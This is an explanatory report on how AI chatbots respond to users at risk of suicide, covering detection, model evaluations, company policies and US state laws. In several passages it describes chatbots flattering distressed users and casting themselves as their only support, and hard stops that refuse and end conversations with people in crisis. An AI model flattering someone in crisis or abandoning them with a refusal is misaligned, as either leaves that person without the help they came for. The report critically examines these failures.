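A mild response should also keep the person talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that the open-source model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk accumulated. Someone in danger could take that as rejection, and the chatbot would lose the chance to gather more information.

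Asking about suicide is a mild response that also improves detection. Suppose the chatbot asks everyone flagged in the example, and 60% of those at risk say yes, as do 1% of the others. Then 810 people at risk and about 100 others would say yes, so 89% of those who say yes would be at risk. Stronger action would be much easier to justify for this group. But 540 people at risk would say no, so the chatbot should not treat a denial as proof of safety.

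Human reviewers could not check every flag on a large service. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the classifier in this example would raise about 13.6 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need more than 28,000 full-time reviewers. Companies have to reserve human review for the most serious cases, so the automated system must rate severity accurately. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated severity.

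### What detection costs in privacy

To find the 1,500 people at risk, the classifier also has to scan the messages of the other 998,500. Most of them will never notice the scan, but the loss of privacy grows with each further step. After a safety summary, a record of something a person said in distress remains when the conversation ends, and if there is human review, a stranger may read it.

Companies limit what they share about users' conversations. A Trusted Contact notice includes the general reason for concern but no quotations or transcripts, and Anthropic does not send users' conversations to helplines. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

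Users still have limited control over what they have confided. In its data FAQ, OpenAI warns people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review. Someone in crisis is unlikely to have read this, and can hardly ask for help without disclosing something sensitive. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. It did not say in its announcement of safety summaries whether deleting a chat also deletes the summary.

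Privacy also affects how well detection works. If people who fear being judged or detained learn that a disclosure may be recorded or read by a human reviewer, some may welcome the protection. Others may stop writing openly, leaving only hints to detect. None of these studies measured how many people would stop writing openly.

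## What should a chatbot say and do in a crisis?

A chatbot should acknowledge the person's pain, ask directly about suicide, find out how immediate the danger is and help them reach another person. It should keep talking with them while they do. Clinicians broadly agree on these steps but disagree about when a chatbot should end a conversation. There is very little evidence about which replies lead people to get help.

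### Three replies to one message

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot at one in the morning, "My wife moved out three weeks ago and I've let the kids down as well. I can't see the point of carrying on."

In a hard stop, the chatbot might say, "I can't help with this. If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988," and then refuse to continue. This reply contains nothing dangerous and names a real service, the American crisis line. But the chatbot hasn't found out whether the user is suicidal or which country they are in, and the user must now contact a stranger or be alone.

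A sycophantic chatbot might answer, "Of course you feel that way after what she did. You don't owe anyone an explanation. I understand you, and I'm here whenever you need me." He may find this much more comforting, but the reply treats his hopelessness as a sensible conclusion, blames his wife without evidence and suggests that the chatbot understands him better than other people do. It also ignores the possibility that he wants to die.

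A better reply would be, "That sounds very painful, losing your wife and feeling that you've let your children down. When you say you can't see the point of carrying on, are you thinking about killing yourself?" This acknowledges his feeling of failure without agreeing that he has failed. The question is plain because he could answer a vaguer one, such as "Are you safe?", without mentioning suicide. Asking people about suicide doesn't seem to give them the idea.

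### How the conversation might continue

Suppose he replies, "Yes. It's worse tonight." The chatbot needs to find out how close he is to acting. It could ask whether he thinks he might do it tonight, whether he has a plan, and whether anything he would use is nearby. It doesn't need the details, and going through them could make the plan feel more real. If he has already hurt himself or is about to, the chatbot should skip these questions, tell him to call emergency services now, and urge him to get to someone nearby.

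In this example, he has a plan but doesn't think he will act on it, and what he would use is in the house. The chatbot could ask, "Could you put it somewhere hard to get at tonight, or ask someone to take it away?" Clinicians call this means restriction, and it is a standard part of a safety plan. The chatbot can't check that he has done it, but severe suicidal states often pass within hours, so even a small obstacle may help him get through the night.

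If he instead asks for information that would make an attempt easier, the chatbot should refuse and continue the conversation: "I won't help with that, but I do want to keep talking about tonight." It should do the same if he presents the request as fiction or asks for practical help with preparing to die. Many models in Transluce's tests handled such requests badly.

Chatbots often advise people to "reach out to someone you trust", which leaves a person who can barely think to work out whom to contact and what to say. A question like "Who would you want with you tonight?" is easier to act on. If the person names his brother, the chatbot can help him write a message, such as "I'm having a really bad night. Can you ring me?" Ajmani and colleagues' experts had in mind this kind of bridge to other people.

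His brother may be asleep, so he also needs a service that suits him. If his children are in the next room, he may prefer to text. If he is afraid that a helpline will send the police, the chatbot shouldn't promise otherwise, because some do. It could tell him this and help him look for a service whose policy he can accept.

While someone in crisis waits to hear from his brother, the chatbot can keep him company. Talking about football for ten minutes may calm him, but the chatbot should later ask again how he is. Once his brother rings, the chatbot should encourage him to focus on the call.

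These steps come mainly from what works when people help each other. In their systematic review *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for research on how chatbots' replies affect people's short- and long-term clinical outcomes.

### Five behaviours that clinicians look for

Researchers have turned some of these steps into a checklist. For Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, four licensed mental health professionals defined five behaviours that they considered the minimum for an adequate reply:

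- acknowledging the specific risk ("You are thinking about hurting yourself")
- expressing empathy or concern
- encouraging the person to seek help
- naming a specific service, such as a crisis line
- inviting the person to say more about the same problem

The researchers sent six models statements about several kinds of emergency, including suicidal thoughts, domestic abuse and threats to other people. Each statement started a new conversation. Clinicians then marked whether each behaviour was present, giving scores from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

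ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4.1, always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek help, but it never invited them to keep talking. Grok, by contrast, scored 0.83 for inviting further conversation and zero for naming a service. Claude 3.7 had the highest average, 0.88, followed by Gemini at 0.67. The ChatGPT and Grok results show that an average can hide large gaps in a reply. The study covered only 180 replies, and companies have since replaced all six models.

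The checklist also leaves out several things the man in the example needs. A chatbot could earn full marks without asking whether he plans to act tonight, suggesting that he make the house safer, or refusing a dangerous request.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues used the same five behaviours in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, but followed whole conversations with one open-source model, OLMo-2-32b. They recruited 43 American mental health professionals and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a diagnosis of depression. The order differed between clients, and the participants worded each disclosure themselves. They assessed each reply from the model before sending the next message.

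OLMo nearly always expressed empathy and told the client to seek help, but it invited further conversation in only 14% of its 829 replies. Invitations became rarer as the client disclosed more. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the model was only 16% as likely to invite them to continue at the seventh message as at the first. It acknowledged risk more often over the same period, so the drop in invitations does not seem to result from a failure to detect the danger.

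Judd and colleagues think a person could experience this as stigma or dismissal, especially if they chose a chatbot to avoid being judged. The study can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of conversation length, because every new message added another risk factor. It also tested only one model, which isn't widely used. In tests of newer commercial chatbots, most offered to keep talking but had a different problem.

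### When the person refuses help

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond after someone turns down a helpline. In September 2026 the researchers ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

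Chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies and nearly always named a specific resource. They differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Advised making surroundings safer | Offered to keep talking | Recommended help again after the subject changed |
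|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 64.7% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

The last column gives a share of conversations, and the others give shares of replies to refusals. The scripted refusals ended once a chatbot stopped recommending help, so chatbots that kept recommending it for longer contributed many more replies.

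Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.7 mostly repeated the recommendation to seek outside help and did little else. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety and offered to continue the conversation, but it stopped recommending outside help almost immediately. The study's measure of persistence can't distinguish a chatbot that has stopped recommending help for good from one that pauses to ask a question before trying again, as a good counsellor might. Claude Opus 5.5 may sometimes have only paused, since it recommended help again in 76% of conversations after the subject changed, compared with 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

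Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). In one scripted refusal, the user called the chatbot "the only one I can actually talk to". A chatbot that simply accepts this role may confirm the user's belief that nobody else would listen.

Asking why the person doesn't want help is often better than repeating the advice or dropping it. If the man in the example writes, "I'm not ringing a helpline," the chatbot could ask, "What puts you off?" If he is afraid of waking the children, he could text instead. If he has had a bad experience with a helpline, contacting his brother may be more realistic. Gatekeeper training teaches laypeople to look for such obstacles, but chatbots asked about them in only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%).

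After the subject changed, chatbots recommended help again in 68.4% of conversations that began with a statement of intent to die, compared with 40.0% of those that began with a passive wish to be dead. In all five pairs that the researchers compared, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner than the older one, and persistence roughly halved in the two OpenAI pairs. This doesn't necessarily make the newer versions less safe. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and ten identical recommendations could drive someone away.

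Unlike real people, the scripted user never explained a refusal or changed their mind. The researchers also tested the models through their APIs, so the results don't reflect the banners and other safeguards in the companies' apps.

### Should a chatbot ever end the conversation?

The main argument for a hard stop is that a chatbot can't give harmful advice in a conversation it has ended. This argument is strongest for long conversations, in which safety training can weaken. Ending the conversation also prevents the chatbot from becoming someone's only company night after night. Kristie Carrier is asking a court to require hard stops in ChatGPT.

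The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, also takes a strict line in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*. It wants systems to "interrupt and redirect to real-world help every time" a conversation turns to methods of self-harm, including in role-play and hypothetical questions. It also asks for a warm handoff to a crisis service, which would do much more than give a teenager a phone number.

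Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis amounts to abandoning them and may harm them. They report research in which users found hard stops dismissive. In FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*, Ateev Mehrotra, a co-author of the 2025 RAND study, imagines cautious lawyers telling developers not to answer anything that contains the word "suicide". He says, "And that's not what we want."

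Continuing to talk also has risks, because the chatbot may replace the people it should be leading the user towards. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) deducts marks from a companion chatbot for abruptly changing the subject after someone discloses a crisis, and also for presenting itself as better than human relationships.

Much of this dispute concerns two different actions, refusing a request and ending a conversation. A chatbot can refuse every request for dangerous information and still ask the person what is happening tonight. The harder case is a long conversation in which the model has already begun to give harmful replies. The company could then switch to a more careful model or bring in a person. If it can do neither, ending the conversation is better than sending another harmful reply, though it may leave the user alone at a dangerous moment.

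Clinical judgement and users' accounts support this view, but nobody has shown in a trial that people are safer when a chatbot keeps talking to them than when it ends the conversation. Specialists were also divided on the question. In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices for two days, including staff from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, clinicians, crisis services and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* reports that they discussed whether chatbots should actively continue conversations with people in crisis and whether they should do more than link to a helpline.

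### Helplines and warm handoffs

Helplines seem to help the people who use them. The epidemiologist Madelyn Gould and her colleagues studied suicidal callers to American crisis lines in the 2000s and found that callers' intent to die, hopelessness and emotional pain lessened during the call. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better without the call.

It is unclear whether showing someone a crisis line's number leads them to call it. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes that he knows of only one study of uptake. About a third of users in that study said they would follow the suggestion, but nobody checked how many did, and Insel expects that the real share was far lower. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching online about suicide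 called it. None of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents reported calling one.

People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help, which psychologists call help negation. A banner with a crisis line number may therefore work least well for those in most danger. It is still very easy to show, and would be worthwhile even if only a few people in a hundred called. But a company can't assume that someone has received help just because it showed them the number.

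With a warm handoff, the man wouldn't have to find a number, dial it and explain everything again. If he agreed, the chatbot could open a text conversation with a crisis counsellor in the same window, send a short summary he had approved, and stay until the counsellor replied. Insel also suggests human navigators who could book an appointment for the following days.

Handoffs would create new problems. The man might wait a long time for a reply, or regret sharing the summary. The counsellor might send the police to his home, and he should know that before he agrees. Crisis services would also need many more staff. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate accepted a twenty-minute conversation, the conversations would take 40,000 hours a week. That would require more than 1,300 counsellors, each talking to users for 30 hours a week.

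Participants in the March workshop considered the handoff a central and largely unsolved problem. Most of the existing evidence comes from clinics, and a handoff from software may work less well because no human relationship carries over.

### Alerting someone else

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult user name one adult they know as a contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the notice, which goes by email, text message or the app and links to advice on what to say to the user. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

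The suggested opening lines may be the most useful part, because the user can use them to contact the person without waiting for the reviewers. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not accurately reflect what the user is going through. The contact may also be asleep, frightened or the wrong person to ask, such as a partner who has since become abusive.

The feature only works for people who set it up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone in crisis may find setting it up difficult. The man in the example would have had to name his brother before the crisis, and his brother would have had to accept.

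Some people hide their distress from everyone who might serve as a contact. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. She died in 2024, before Trusted Contact existed. We can't know whether she would have used it, but people determined not to worry their families have a reason not to sign up. A chatbot could invite users to choose a contact when they first mention feeling low, well before a crisis.

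Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if OpenAI's system detects acute distress. A parent who learns of the danger can sit with their child, remove dangerous items and arrange care. But some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. For example, an alert could expose a teenager who doesn't feel safe coming out at home to rejection or punishment. Teenagers who expect this may switch to an account their parents can't see. Alerts therefore need to reveal as little as possible about the cause of the distress, and reviewers need an alternative to alerting parents when the home seems unsafe.

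Emergency services can reach someone who is already injured or about to act when a friend is too far away to help. But an unwanted police visit can turn violent or end in involuntary hospitalisation, and the company running the chatbot may not know where the user is. Most automated flags are false alarms, so a flag alone doesn't justify sending the police.

Chatbots do not have doctors' legal and ethical duties to intervene when a patient is in immediate danger. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that passed self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI had said in September 2025 that it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager whose parents it could not reach. For adults, the chatbot's best option is usually to urge the user to call emergency services, or to ask anyone with them to call.

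### What the companies do

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published in June 2026, sorts companies' responses into six common types of intervention. These interventions range from referring people to crisis lines to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, in which the person focuses on their immediate surroundings to calm down. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' published policies in February. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's May announcement and, because their comparison covered general-purpose chatbots, with Character.AI's statements from 2024 and 2025.

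| Company | Stated response to suicide or self-harm | Children and teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Empathy, grounding exercises, local helplines, optional alert to a trusted contact | Parental alerts and other protections |
| Anthropic | Training against agreement with hopeless thoughts; a classifier triggers a crisis banner | Adults only |
| Google | Redirects flagged messages to crisis resources without continuing | Parental controls for younger children |
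| Meta | Gives developers who use its Llama models tools to block replies or add banners | Separate safety approach for teenagers |
| xAI | Forbids promoting self-harm; shares crisis resources | Minimum age of 13 and a children's mode |
| Character.AI | Pop-up that directs users to a helpline | No open-ended chats for under-18s since November 2025 |

OpenAI is the only company in the table with a documented way to alert someone the user knows, though this is not a warm handoff to a counsellor. In February, Saltz and Leibowicz found that every company they examined went no further than referring users to outside services.

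The policies are a poor guide to what users will experience. Google's guidelines describe something close to a hard stop, but when Saltz and Leibowicz collected sample replies to a question about self-harm, Gemini wrote a long, sympathetic answer with coping techniques and several sources of help. Google's models also differ from one another. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash offered to keep talking in 0.7% of its replies to refusals, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

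xAI's practice seems to have become more consistent. Saltz and Leibowicz noted reports that Grok only sometimes shared crisis resources, whereas Grok 4.7 urged outside help in 96.7% of its replies to refusals. Its weakness in September was that it seldom asked whether the person was safe.

The API results for Anthropic's Claude leave out an important safeguard, the crisis banner that people may see in the Claude app. Claude may stop mentioning helplines after someone refuses to call one, but the banner may still be on their screen. The banner only partly makes up for this, because it can't ask why they don't want to call.

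Meta's documents describe what other developers can do with Llama and contain little about Meta's own assistant. Muse Spark and Llama 4 Maverick also scored very differently on DistressBench, so conclusions about Llama may not apply to Meta's newer models. Nepal and colleagues did not test any model from Meta or Character.AI.

Some outside organisations are trying to set common standards. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* announces that the American text helpline will help define how AI products should respond to young people's self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Participants in the March workshop also wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversation data for researchers. With users' consent, it could compare replies and find out which led people to contact a friend, a counsellor or a helpline.

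## What do laws and regulators require?

Most American laws on chatbots and suicide require companies to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service and to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Three states have such laws in force and nine more have passed laws that take effect in 2027, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year.

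| Law | Main duties | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Crisis protocol, AI notices | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis protocol, AI notices, rules for known minors, referral reports | In force since 1 January 2026; reports start on 1 July 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Age checks, time limits, parental controls, stronger crisis duties for minors | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |
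| Hawaii | Crisis protocol, AI notices, rules for minors | In force |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Crisis protocol, AI notices and, except in Rhode Island, rules for minors | Take effect in 2027 |
| Illinois, therapy act | Ban on offering AI therapy | In force since 1 August 2025 |

### Crisis protocols

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the company must publish details of the protocol online. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

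New York's law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, including self-injury without intent to die, and a referral when the system detects either. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Both laws would require a referral if a user wrote "I'm thinking of killing myself", but probably not if the user only hinted at it, as in the earlier request to rehome a dog. Neither law requires the chatbot to ask about suicide, find out how immediate the danger is or bring in a person, so a hard stop that displays a helpline number would probably comply with both.

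California's wording may even encourage companies to make chatbots shut down conversations about suicide. From 2027, companies must report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, that could include asking someone directly whether they are thinking about suicide, as clinicians recommend. A company could reasonably argue that lawmakers meant only harmful responses, but a cautious lawyer might prefer a chatbot that avoids the subject.

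Some newer laws have additional requirements. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what else the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Several states also require the protocol to cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

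In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a much stronger duty in draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and interaction. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors and elderly users would have to name such a contact when they registered. The draft is not binding, and regulators often change draft rules before adopting them.

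Human takeover would address the main weakness of the American laws, but it would need a very large staff. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 7,100 an hour. An automatic call to a relative could also endanger someone whose family is the cause of the crisis.

### Which chatbots count as companions?

California law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with some video game characters and voice assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it does not require a product to be designed for companionship.

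New York's definition is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that the law doesn't cover its product, even if a user regularly confides in it.

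Technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). An exemption for general-purpose chatbots would exclude most of the people these laws are meant to protect, because those chatbots have by far the most users in distress.

### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

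New York requires that every user of an AI companion be told they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day. It must also appear at least every three hours while an interaction continues. California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Companies must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and by default must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Washington's law will go further by requiring companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user.

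These rules address deception, which is rarely the problem for someone in crisis. Many respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' study chose a chatbot because it was not a person.

A notice that a chatbot is not human may also fail to correct the false belief that matters most in a delusional crisis. A chatbot can truthfully say that it is not human and then claim to be conscious, as many of the models in DelusionEval did. For children, Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. SB 243 contains no such rule for adults.

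### Limits for minors

A 2025 California bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited offering a child a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. According to DLA Piper (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it might have stopped children from using conversational bots at all. Connecticut has since passed a law with a similar test. The law also restricts offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services.

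Newsom signed SB 243 instead, which critics thought was too weak. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* quotes James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, as saying the law gave families "minimal protections". The law's rules for minors apply only if the company knows the user's age.

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, closes that loophole by requiring companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. According to Eichen and Leong, apps will largely determine age by receiving an age bracket from the phone's operating system. Websites will have to follow state regulations, which in their proposed form do not accept a user's own statement of age.

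*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets defaults that only a parent can change. They limit a child's use of a companion chatbot to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations. The memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, which seems to allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from confiding in a suitable adult.

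The one-hour limit fits the evidence that some chatbots become less safe in long conversations. But the law makes no explicit exception for a child who is in crisis when the hour ends. Unless the company plans for this, the limit could end the conversation during the crisis.

If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, offer the child a direct connection to 988 or an equivalent helpline, or do both. It can notify the parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child. A company can therefore offer the helpline without alerting a parent, although *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents. This option protects children who are not safe at home, but it means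 that some parents will not hear of the danger in time.

If a company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must also notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These conversations could give courts and researchers a fuller record than the excerpts in a complaint.

Larger companies must also pay for an independent safety audit of existing chatbots by January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which may include makers of small companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

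Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. This appears to leave a six-month gap in which California would not require the three-hourly reminders for minors, although the crisis protocol for users of all ages would still apply.

### Reporting crisis referrals

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires each company to report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report must give the number of crisis referral notices the company issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols. It must not include personal information.

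The number of notices will be hard to interpret. If each flag in the earlier classifier example produced one notice, the company would report 11,335 notices, although only 1,350 of the people flagged were at risk. A company with the same users and a worse classifier might report half as many and appear to have fewer people in crisis. A rise from one year to the next could mean more distress, better detection or more false alarms.

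Lawmakers had considered requiring more. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required the company to count how often it detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The second count would have been seriously flawed because it would have treated a chatbot that carefully asked about suicide like one that introduced the idea harmfully. That version also required regular independent audits. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters, according to a later legislative analysis.

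None of this will show how many people contacted a crisis service. Companies could count how many users pressed a call or text button without recording what they said afterwards, but SB 243 does not require this.

### Bans on offering AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

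The Illinois act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not "purport to offer therapy". It penalises providers rather than users, so an Illinois resident can still talk to ChatGPT about depression. It is less clear whether OpenAI would be offering therapy in that conversation. The reply might well be intended to improve the user's mental health, but OpenAI could argue that it never presented the product as therapy.

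The rules for licensed professionals are much clearer. These professionals may use AI for administration and tasks such as preparing notes, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions or mental states. A therapist in Illinois therefore could not give a client a chatbot to guide exposure exercises between sessions, even if the therapist read every conversation. Using a system to scan a client's messages for suicidal intent might also be unlawful. The same client could still use a general-purpose chatbot without a therapist's oversight.

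The act is a reasonable response to companies that sell untested software as a therapist. But its strictest rules apply to supervised use, which most resembles the conditions in which Therabot and Kai produced their results.

Other states restrict what a chatbot or its maker may claim. California's AB 489 prohibits AI developers from stating or implying that a licensed health professional provides the chatbot's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws specifically about mental health chatbots, including those in Illinois, Nevada and Utah. These rules may keep users from mistaking a character called a psychologist for a real psychologist, but they do not improve the advice.

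### Medical-device review

American law defines a medical device partly by its intended use. Software can qualify if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this intent mainly by the maker's claims, though it can also consider the product's design and how the company distributes it.

Whether an app needs FDA review depends largely on what the company says it is for. An app advertised as a treatment for depression would normally need review before it could be sold. An assistant advertised for "anything on your mind" would not, even if it used the same language model, gave identical replies and had far more depressed users. The FDA also generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone, so a company can often avoid review by promising to reduce stress rather than to treat an anxiety disorder.

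There is a good argument for judging products by their purpose, since people also look for comfort in diaries, novels and search engines, and the FDA could not sensibly review all of them. But the rule puts the heaviest burden on companies that state a medical purpose and try to prove that their product works. A company can avoid that burden by making no medical claim, even if it knows that many users confide suicidal thoughts to its chatbot.

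In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to assess generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any at that point. The committee's advice does not bind the agency. Stricter review of therapeutic devices would not by itself bring general-purpose chatbots within the definition of a medical device.

Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated by the FDA as a medical device. Deciding where treatment begins will be difficult. Helping a 15-year-old breathe slowly during a panic attack could count as treatment or as ordinary support, and the same law requires timely support in a suicidal crisis.

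### Inquiries and suits under existing law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can act whether or not a chatbot is a companion or a medical device. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into several AI companies over the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. These steps are meant to gather evidence, and none is a finding that a company broke the law.

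States can also sue without new legislation. Florida is among the states that have sued OpenAI, but it still has to prove its allegations.

### Should the law require referrals?

One argument for mandatory referrals is that a banner takes only a few seconds to read, and many people in crisis may not know that they can text a helpline. If a referral led 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate to contact a service they would not otherwise have used, that would be 12,000 people a week. A legal minimum also applies to companies that would otherwise do nothing.

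Supporters can point to evidence that crisis lines save lives. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) cites a study that linked the launch of 988 to 11% fewer youth suicide deaths than projected, or nearly 4,400 fewer over 18 months. Lines for Life, which runs crisis lines, presents the finding as proof that connecting people to 988 reduces their risk. The study supports having a good national helpline, but it compared deaths with a projection and did not test referrals from chatbots.

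The main objection to these rules is that companies can comply without helping anyone. It is unclear how many people call a crisis line number they see in a chat, and a chatbot can show one and still supply harmful material. A company that fears a lawsuit may have its chatbot show the number after every sad remark, or repeat it and do little else. This could drive away people who were still willing to talk.

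These objections are stronger against laws that treat a referral as the whole response than against laws that simply require one. A chatbot can show a cris​is hotline banner while it asks what is wrong and helps the person contact a friend, so the required referral doesn't have to replace better care. Oregon's requirement for a further, clinically informed response is more promising than repeating the same hotline number, though nobody has yet seen how companies will carry it out.

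Where referrals are mandatory, companies can't lawfully withhold them from a comparison group, but they can randomly vary how they offer help. One group might see a phone number, another a button that opens a text conversation with a counsellor, and a third the same button after the chatbot has asked what puts them off calling. Comparing how many people in each group reached a counsellor would give lawmakers much better evidence than the number of notices sent.
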